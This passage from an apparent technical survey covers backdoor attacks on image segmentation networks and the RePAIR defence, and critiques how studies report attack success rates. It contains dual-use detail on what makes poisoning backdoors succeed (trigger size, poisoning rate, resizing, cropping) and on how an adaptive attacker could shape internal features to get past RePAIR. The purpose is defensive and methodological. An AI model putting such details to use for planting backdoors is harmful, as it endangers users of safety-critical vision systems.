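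On DeepLabV3+, it reduced the ASRs of IBA, OFBA and BADSEG's car-to-road attack to below 4% without lowering average clean mIoU. It had no effect on ConSeg, whose ASR stayed at 86.23%. This fits the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), which reports that many older trigger-reconstruction methods work against reusable patches.

But the defence can fail even when an attack uses a reusable patch. BADSEG's car-to-person and road-to-car attacks use patches, and their ASRs stayed above 94%. Segment Cleanse also did little to protect SegFormer from any of the attacks, possibly because Brosch and Maag retrained only the decoder, the last part of the network. SegFormer's decoder is small, so a backdoor in the earlier layers could have survived.

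### How RePAIR works

Brosch and Maag report that few defences are designed specifically for segmentation. Their own defence, RePAIR (October 2026), corrects the output of a backdoored network without changing its weights. It relies on their observation that a backdoor can change the final label much more than it changes the features inside the network. For example, the network may label a car with the trigger as road even though its internal features for that car still resemble those for other cars.

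They model the attack as a transfer of probability from the victim class v to the target class t:

q_v = p_v − ξ, q_t = p_t + ξ

Here p is the probability without the trigger, q is the probability with it, and ξ is the amount transferred. The target class becomes more probable than the victim class when ξ is greater than (p_v − p_t)/2. If a pixel would have an 80% probability for car and 10% for road without the trigger, the trigger has to move more than 35 percentage points from car to road. RePAIR has no access to p or ξ, so it estimates the correction from other pixels.

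The defender supplies the network and a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. For a convolutional network, the method works roughly as follows.

1. Average the internal features of the pixels that the network assigns to each class. This gives a typical feature vector for each class.
2. Find the class whose typical vector is most similar to each pixel's features, and compare it with the pixel's final label. A pixel with car features and a road label counts as evidence for a car-to-road backdoor.
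3. Add up this evidence for every ordered pair of classes. Accept a pair only if it stands out clearly from the others.
4. Discard pool images in which evidence of the victim class has collapsed, or has weakened while the shift towards the target is unusually strong. Use the remaining images as a reference.
5. In each new image, mark the pixels whose features contradict their labels. Also mark pixels where the target's lead over the victim is larger than in similar reference pixels.
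6. Move the features of the marked pixels towards those of reference pixels from the victim class, and run the rest of the network again.
7. If the target still scores too high, raise the victim's score and lower the target's by the same amount.

The last step uses the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. If the victim scores 2, the target scores 5 and the required lead is 1, the full correction adds 2 to the victim's score and subtracts 2 from the target's, giving 4 and 3. For less certain pixels, RePAIR may apply only part of this correction.

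Changing the features of one pixel can affect the labels of its neighbours. RePAIR therefore restores the original label of any unmarked pixel that the repair has changed to the target class.

Transformers need a different second step because no single layer of SegFormer contained enough evidence of the victim class. RePAIR measures how similar a pixel's features are to the two classes in several layers, and a small logistic classifier combines the results. This classifier's training labels come from the network's own predictions, so the defender still doesn't have to annotate anything.

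### A bound on the remaining attack

Brosch and Maag bound the ASR after the repair by

ASR_after ≤ ASR_before · [m + (1 − m) · r] + n

where m is the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to mark, r is the share of marked ones that keep the target label after the repair, and n is the share of victim pixels that newly receive the target label.

For example, take an initial ASR of 0.9. RePAIR misses 10% of the attacked pixels, fails to repair 20% of those it marks and adds new errors on 0.01 of the victim pixels:

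0.9 · [0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2] + 0.01 = 0.9 · 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.262

At most 26.2% of the victim pixels would then have the attacker's label. The formula separates the ways a repair can fail, but it doesn't guarantee a low ASR for a new network. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure m, r or n.

They also prove that m can't exceed the share of attacked pixels that have lost their internal evidence of the victim class, though this limit applies only if RePAIR has found the correct pair. The defence therefore depends on how much of that evidence survives.

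### Measured results

Brosch and Maag tested RePAIR on Cityscapes with a poisoning rate of 10%. All the attacks relabelled cars as road, except BADSEG's. The table gives ASR in per cent, except in the last row, which gives clean mIoU averaged over the eight attacked networks.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, no defence | DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse | DeepLabV3+, RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | SegFormer, Segment Cleanse | SegFormer, RePAIR |
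|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, nearest neighbour injection | 88.56 | 0.36 | 1.18 | 26.43 | 21.07 | 0.00 |
| IBA, pixel random labelling | 97.41 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 28.71 | 22.71 | 0.00 |
| ConSeg | 86.23 | 86.23 | 1.51 | 89.15 | 75.46 | 0.54 |
| OFBA | 60.83 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 45.32 | 36.98 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.49 | 3.31 | 2.35 | 87.39 | 80.67 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.03 | 94.20 | 1.00 | 86.24 | 85.30 | 0.00 |
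| BADSEG, road to car | 96.87 | 96.85 | 0.46 | 94.11 | 94.11 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 96.82 | 36.95 | 7.86 | 95.46 | 92.91 | 0.31 |
| Average clean mIoU | 73.28 | 74.14 | 74.50 | 75.80 | 75.77 | 72.30 |

RePAIR is the only defence in this comparison that worked against every attack on both architectures without making the network unusable. Clean mIoU rose by about one point on DeepLabV3+ and fell by 3.5 points on SegFormer. Without a backdoor, the two architectures scored 78.74% and 80.46%, respectively.

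The paper gives clean mIoU only as an average and a range, so the loss in clean mIoU for each attack is unknown. On SegFormer, the range was 48.28% to 80.29% without a defence and 53.14% to 77.10% with RePAIR. At least one attack had therefore badly damaged the network before any repair.

The zeros for SegFormer look almost too good, because even a network without a backdoor usually labels a few car pixels as road. RePAIR must therefore also be overriding ordinary mistakes. It may do this partly by labelling doubtful road pixels as car, which would help explain the loss of clean accuracy.

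The measures also leave out how many attacked car pixels regain the label "car". ASR falls if a car pixel changes from road to any other class, and PBA ignores the victim pixels. Since RePAIR moves pixels towards the victim class, most of them probably return to it, but the car IoU on triggered images would test this directly.

### Where RePAIR fails or does nothing

RePAIR was weaker on Pascal VOC, where the attacks relabelled people as background. On DeepLabV3+, it cut BADSEG's ASR from 92.14% to 19.67% and OFBA's from 99.71% to 8.51%. On SegFormer, it cut both ASRs from above 95% to 0.5% or less. The other attacks had ASRs of only 4.83% to 16.12% before the repair, so their results provide little evidence about the defence.

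Brosch and Maag explain that the background class on VOC mixes many things and covers much of the image. Ordinary confusion between people and background can therefore look like evidence of a backdoor. After the repair, clean mIoU averaged 58.21% on DeepLabV3+ and 76.17% on SegFormer, but they give no figures without the defence for comparison.

RePAIR acts only if a pair of classes stands out, at least 24 reference images pass its checks, and the reference images cover at least 75% of the classes. Otherwise, the network's output stays as it was, including any labels that the attacker has changed. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, and its VOC results include only cases in which RePAIR acted.

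The method could also fail if the image pool contains no triggered images, because the backdoor would stay inactive and the pool might hold too little evidence to identify the pair. A developer checking a network before release may have only clean photographs. The tests do not vary the share of triggered images, so they don't show how many the method needs.

RePAIR also infers only one victim class and one target class. In a test by Abbasi and colleagues, one ConSeg backdoor relabelled cars, people and riders as road, with an ASR above 98% for each. Correcting only one of these three victim classes would leave the other two open to attack. The RePAIR tests included neither this kind of attack nor BADSEG's attacks on chosen cars and red cars.

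Brosch and Maag did not test RePAIR against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker would try to make the internal features of a triggered car resemble road as well. If RePAIR then missed half of the attacked pixels and the other values in the worked example stayed the same, the bound would rise from 26.2% to 55%. An attacker who can only poison the data has indirect control over those features, while one who trains the network can shape them directly, as BadVSFM does with SAM 2's encoder.

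## Why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked

Most headline success rates for segmentation attacks come from separate studies, each with its own data, network and definition of success, so they cannot be ranked. Brosch and Maag tested eight backdoors on the same dataset and the same two networks, which makes those success rates directly comparable.

### The headline results side by side

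The table lists main results from ten studies. For scores that count what is left after an attack, the clean score is in brackets.

| Attack | Year | Dataset | Model | Budget or poisoning rate | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Adversary Generation | 2017 | VOC | FCN (VGG) | No fixed limit | mIoU left | 4.09% (65.49%) |
| Universal false scene | 2017 | Cityscapes | FCN-8s | 10/255 | All pixels that match a false map | 91.0% |
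| Universal pedestrian hiding | 2017 | Cityscapes | FCN-8s | 10/255 | Predicted person pixels that get any other label | 92% |
| HBA, black line | 2021 | ADE20K | DeepLabV3 | Nearly 20% | Person pixels labelled palm tree | 77.9% |
| FIBA | 2021 | KiTS-19 | DenseUNet | 30% | Tumour pixels labelled kidney | 71.44% |
| ALMAProx | 2022 | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+ | No fixed limit | Median noise that makes 99% of pixels wrong | 0.24/255 |
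| CosPGD, 100 steps | 2023 | VOC | DeepLabV3 | 8/255 | mIoU left | 0.005% (76.17%) |
| VAFA | 2023 | Synapse | UNETR | q_max = 30 | Dice left | 29.8% (74.3%) |
| IBA, pixel random labelling | 2023 | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 10% | Car pixels labelled road | 95.14% |
| DarkSAM, point prompts | 2024 | Cityscapes | SAM | 10/255 | Overlap of outlines left | 0.07% (50.70%) |
| BADSEG, road to car | 2026 | BDD100K | ConvNeXt-T | 20% | Pixels in a chosen patch of road labelled car | 98.35% |
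| BADSEG, mask erasure | 2026 | LabPics | SAM 2 | Not stated | Erased masks, unit undefined | 90.82% |

The rows cannot be ranked mainly because they measure different outcomes. Hiding a pedestrian under any wrong label is easier than forcing one particular label. CosPGD's score of almost zero means that nearly every label is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the false map would fool anyone. ALMAProx fixes the amount of damage in advance and measures how much noise is needed to cause it. The rows also differ in whether a high number means the attack succeeded or failed, but that is easy to correct.

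The same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on the score used. When Metzen and colleagues transferred their false-scene pattern to a PSPNet, it destroyed the correct output but barely produced the false scene.

### Which pixels count, and against what reference

Li and colleagues scored their person-to-palm backdoor against the attacker's label map in three ways. They also scored a clean DeepLabV3 on the same images.

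| Score | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Person pixels labelled palm (ASR) | 0% | 77.9% |
| All pixels that match the attacker's map | 67.5% | 74.2% |
| mIoU with the attacker's map | 26.0% | 26.2% |

The clean network already matches two thirds of the attacker's map, because the map is wrong only where there are people. The mIoU hardly changes, since ADE20K has 150 classes and each contributes at most 0.7 points to the average. A paper that reported only the last row would make a working backdoor seem ineffective.

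Even when an attack replaces the whole map, its measured success depends on the metric. In the attack that makes DeepLabV3 output one fixed road scene, 96.9% of pixels matched the scene, but the mIoU with it was 78.5%. With grass as the trigger, the pixel match was 63.3% and the mIoU was 35.8%. Large regions dominate the pixel count, but mIoU weights all classes equally, so poor matches on small classes lower it more.

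The choice of reference labels can also change the success rate. Metzen and colleagues use the network's prediction on the clean image as the reference, because a real attacker wouldn't have the true labels. Suppose a scene has 100 pedestrian pixels, and the network correctly labels 70 of them but also labels 10 other pixels as pedestrian. An attack then hides 63 of the 70 and 9 of the 10. Measured against the prediction, the attack hid 72 of 80 pixels, or 90%. Measured against the true labels, 93% of pedestrian pixels are now wrong, but 30 of those 93 were wrong before the attack.

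The outdoor test of the influencer attack (IBA) has a related problem because Lan and colleagues also used a network's predictions as the reference. This probably explains why the backdoored network's clean mIoU was about 88% outdoors but only 73% on Cityscapes.

### What an average hides

The mIoU of a network with 19 classes falls by four points if the network stops recognising pedestrians, whose IoU was 76%, or if every class loses four points along its edges. Readers need the IoU of each class to distinguish the first fault, which could kill someone, from the second, which might not matter much.

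The score also depends on whether the average pools all N images or treats each one separately:

pooled mIoU = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σₙ TP / Σₙ (TP + FP + FN) ]

image-by-image mIoU = (1/NC) · Σₙ Σ_c [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) ]

C is the number of classes. Halmosi and colleagues computed both on VOC, with and without the background class. The table gives their results in per cent for a normally trained PSPNet and for the robust ConvNeXt-Tiny network under their ten attacks.

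| Average | PSPNet, clean | ConvNeXt-Tiny, clean | ConvNeXt-Tiny, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 68.87 | 72.09 | 32.79 |
| Pooled, no background | 78.84 | 79.68 | 43.14 |
| Image by image | 70.70 | 74.07 | 13.20 |
| Image by image, no background | 43.41 | 42.29 | 7.31 |

The PSPNet in the first column is not under attack, yet its score ranges from 43% to 79%. Under attack, the robust network keeps more than half of its clean score in the second row but only about a sixth in the fourth. "mIoU on VOC" therefore does not fully describe a measurement.

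### The choice of victim

BADSEG's success rate with road as the target class ranged from 94% for cars to 1% for trains, which are rare in the data. IBA's success rate varied less, but still widely. With 15% of the Cityscapes training images poisoned, the basic version relabelled 93.45% of sidewalk pixels as road, 91.68% of building pixels as sky, 74.56% of bus pixels as truck and 64.01% of rider pixels as road. The network was DeepLabV3 throughout.

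Attacking more classes together can raise the attack success rate (ASR) without making the attack more dangerous. Lan and colleagues reported an ASR of 79.20% when they attacked cars and people together, and 86.37% when they added sidewalks. Sidewalks are large and easy to relabel, so the higher rate doesn't show that the attack hid more people.

The victim class also affects poisoned benign accuracy (PBA). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PBA was 3.5 points above clean accuracy when the victim class was train, and slightly below it when the victim class was car. This is probably because the network segments trains badly, so leaving them out raises the average. The higher PBA does not show that the attack is stealthier.

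### Budgets and poisoning rates

The perturbation budget can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Metzen and colleagues' pattern hid 34% of predicted pedestrian pixels in new images at a budget of 2, but 81% at 5. A mediocre method tested at 5 could easily score higher than a much better one tested at 2. VAFA has no such budget, so it cannot be compared with other attacks at an equal budget.

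Poisoning rates look easier to compare because they are all percentages. But 3% of Cityscapes is 89 training images, while 3% of the enlarged VOC training set that Lan and colleagues used is 317. Their basic attack on DeepLabV3 also responded differently to the rate on the two datasets:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, Cityscapes | ASR, VOC |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 43.24% | 24.37% |
| 5% | 62.13% | 75.14% |
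| 10% | 72.31% | 94.13% |

A study using a 3% poisoning rate would find the Cityscapes network easier to backdoor, while one using 5% would find it harder. The victim and target classes also differ, so neither study would isolate the effect of the dataset.

The stated poisoning rate may differ from the actual one. Lan and colleagues normally place the trigger inside a single object and skip any image without enough room. With a trigger 95 pixels wide and a nominal rate of 10%, the ASR on Cityscapes was 0.76%, most likely because hardly any images were poisoned. When they instead placed the trigger at random in images that had no suitable space, the ASR was 92.46%. A reader who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that large triggers don't work.

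### Image size and clean accuracy

Halmosi and colleagues tested the same trained PSPNet that Xu and colleagues had used on Cityscapes. Its clean mIoU fell from 74.6% in the original study to 66.28% in theirs because they shrank each image to 1024 by 512 pixels and left out the tiling and mirroring. They could reproduce the published scores with the original procedure. This eight-point difference from image handling alone is larger than many of the gaps between rival attacks.

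For a backdoor, resizing also changes the trigger. IBA's trigger is 55 pixels wide in an image of 1024 by 512. Shrinking that image to 256 by 256, the size used in the ConSeg tests, reduces the trigger to about 14 by 28 pixels. Pasting the trigger at its original size after the shrinking would make it cover 4.6% of the image instead of 0.6%. Lan and colleagues got an ASR of only 0.78% with a trigger 25 pixels wide at full size, so a rerun that doesn't account for trigger size could make the attack look useless or unusually strong.

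Every success rate, including those measured after a defence, should be reported with clean accuracy. When Lan and colleagues pruned 30 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored DeepLabV3, the basic attack's ASR fell from 93.04% to 84.26%, but clean mIoU fell further, from 73.19% to 57.75%.

### The missing clean baseline

Feng and colleagues don't report how many tumour pixels a clean network labels as kidney, so FIBA's 71.44% may include ordinary errors.

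The published IoU limits how many tumour pixels a clean network can mislabel, because IoU can't be higher than the share of true tumour pixels that the network finds. A clean network with a tumour IoU of 56.19% therefore finds at least about 56% of them and misses at most about 44%. It would label some of the missed pixels as kidney and others as background, so the baseline share of tumour pixels that get the attack's target label without any attack could be anywhere from 0% to about 44%.

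WaNet, the warping attack in the same experiment, suggests that it is well above zero. WaNet's ASR was 21.66%, but tumour IoU was only 3.29 points lower on triggered scans than on clean ones. Let R be the share of tumour pixels found, and let F be the number of false tumour pixels divided by the number of true ones. Then

IoU = R / (1 + F)

IoU equals R / (1 + F). Since R is at most 1 and the clean IoU was 0.5306, 1 + F is at most 1.88. If the trigger left F unchanged, the 3.29-point drop in IoU means R fell by at most 1.88 × 3.29, or about 6 points. At least 15 of WaNet's 21.66 points would then come from pixels the model already misclassified without the trigger.

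This estimate is rough because a trigger that turns tumour into kidney might also remove some false tumour pixels, in which case R could have fallen further. If a similar baseline applied to FIBA, it would explain about a fifth of the reported ASR. FIBA cut tumour IoU by more than 33 points, so it clearly has an effect, but its ASR probably overstates the size of that effect.

Feng and colleagues could have run this control with little extra work. They had already trained a clean network, so they needed only to run it on the triggered scans and count the tumour pixels it labelled as kidney. Li and colleagues did the equivalent for every attack and found baselines between 0% and 16.8%. BADSEG's results also lack this control, which matters most for pairs of classes that networks often confuse, such as sidewalk and road.

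### The same method on three tasks

Feng and colleagues also tested FIBA and its three rivals on classifying skin lesions and detecting artefacts in endoscopy images. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Method | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.85 | 58.99 | 10.53 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 67.60 | 16.32 |
| WaNet | 99.35 | 21.66 | 10.57 |
| FIBA | 99.53 | 71.44 | 16.63 |
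| Unit counted | Images | Pixels | Boxes |
| Poisoning rate | 10 | 30 | 20 |

FIBA's score falls by 28 points from classification to segmentation and by another 55 from segmentation to detection. All four methods show the same decline, so most of it must come from the tasks and their success criteria. A higher poisoning rate didn't offset the decline.

The goals also differed. In classification, the trigger had to make the model label every image as actinic keratosis, while in the other two tasks it had to change one class and leave the rest unchanged. The detector also performed poorly before any attack, with a mean average precision of 19.43% for artefacts, and a detector that misses many artefacts has fewer boxes to relabel.

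The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. FIBA is third of four in classification and first in segmentation and detection, though it leads Blended in detection by only 0.31 points. FIBA's score drops outside classification, so keeping the image's layout intact doesn't guarantee that an attack will score as well on other tasks.

### Three backdoors run again

Zhang and colleagues reran three older backdoor attacks under what they call consistent settings. The table lists their results beside those of other teams. HBA is the black-line attack, and OFBA puts a patch on the victim object.

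| Attack | Tested by | Dataset | Network | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | Li and colleagues (original) | ADE20K | Three networks | Nearly 20% | 77.9–83.2% |
| HBA | Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 5% | 35.36% |
| HBA | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K | ConvNeXt-T | Not stated | 18.15% |
| OFBA | Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 10% | 60.08% |
| OFBA | Brosch and Maag | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+ | 10% | 60.83% |
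| OFBA | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K | ConvNeXt-T | Not stated | 78.59% |
| IBA, basic | Lan and colleagues (original) | Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 20% | 93.04% |
| IBA, version not stated | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K | ConvNeXt-T | Not stated | 83.14% |

Two teams tested OFBA with the same dataset, the same poisoning rate and closely related networks, and their results differ by less than one point. The third result is 18 points higher, but it comes from a different dataset and network. The poisoning rate was probably also twice as high, since BADSEG's own scores in that comparison match its results at 20% poisoning.

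HBA's scores are much harder to reconcile. Lan and colleagues used about a quarter of the original poisoning rate, which could explain much of their lower figure, because IBA is also far weaker at 5% than at 20%. The original study, by Li and colleagues, gives both the trigger size and the poisoning rate, although Lan and colleagues said it did not and cited this as one reason a fair comparison wasn't feasible. Lan and colleagues also raised the black line's ASR from 35.36% to 56.23% by adding their random labels, without changing the trigger.

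Zhang and colleagues' 18.15% may come from a different trigger. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 10.74 decibels for HBA, which corresponds to a mean squared change of 0.084 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. In an image H pixels high, a black line eight pixels deep can cause a mean squared change of at most 8/H, even if it covers only white pixels. The image would have to be less than 95 pixels high for the line to cause a change of 0.084. Either the rerun used a much larger trigger or the team computed the ratio in an unusual way.

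A larger trigger should normally make a backdoor easier to learn, so the low ASR needs another explanation, possibly cropping. Many training procedures crop images at random, and a crop that excludes the top edge would lose the line but keep the false labels. The network would then train on relabelled cars without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't describe their cropping, so this is a guess.

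Zhang and colleagues also draw some comparisons that the reruns don't support. They treat all three older attacks as turning objects into background, but list them beside BADSEG's attacks on road and sidewalk. The fair comparison is with BADSEG's car-to-road attack, which scored 94.28%, 11 points more than IBA. In the original study, IBA's two improved versions had scored 95.46% and 96.75% at a poisoning rate of 20%.

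Lan and colleagues compare IBA with OFBA at a stated poisoning rate of 10%, but the IBA scores they list are identical to their main results at 5%. If they did run OFBA at 10%, the comparison understates IBA's lead.

Small gaps between success rates deserve little weight. Lan and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly one to two points for most repeated tests and 4.55 points for one. Their paper also gives three different success rates, 72.31%, 73.21% and 78.61%, for the basic attack on Cityscapes at 10%.

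### What a comparable report would contain

Most of these problems are cheap to fix, because the missing numbers come from networks and predictions that the researchers already have. A report that others could compare with their own would give:

- the exact pixels, objects or images in the denominator, and whether the reference is the truth or a prediction
- the same score for a clean network, on both clean and triggered images
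- the IoU of every class before and after the attack, with both pooled and image-by-image averages
- results over a range of budgets or poisoning rates, with the number of images actually poisoned
- the image size, cropping and tiling, and the trigger's size in pixels after any resizing
- the spread over several training runs.

Some shared tests for test-time attacks already provide part of this. Halmosi and colleagues published the code for their ten attacks, apply one procedure to every network, and report both kinds of average. The TsallisPGD study of May 2026 controls budgets more closely by comparing several attacks on the same networks with the same number of steps.

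Zhang and colleagues present their 2026 tests as the first benchmark of backdoor defences for segmentation. They ran nine attacks against six defences on one dataset, using the same definition of ASR for old and new attacks. They trained about 500 models for some 150 settings, enough for roughly three runs each, but they do not report the spread between runs. In tests from October 2026, Brosch and Maag add a second architecture and state the poisoning rate, but they average clean mIoU over all the attacks. Both sets of results would be more useful to anyone testing a new backdoor if they included success rates on clean networks and separate accuracy figures for each attack.
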